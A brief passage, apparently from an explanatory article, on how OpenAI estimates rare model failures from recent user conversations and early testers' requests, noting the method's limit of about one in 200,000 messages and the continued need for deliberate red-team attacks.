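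Using the most recent conversations helps a little. A developer could also add requests from early testers, who have had a chance to find out what the new model can do. Even then, OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. OpenAI still needs people to find rare but serious failures by deliberately attacking the model.
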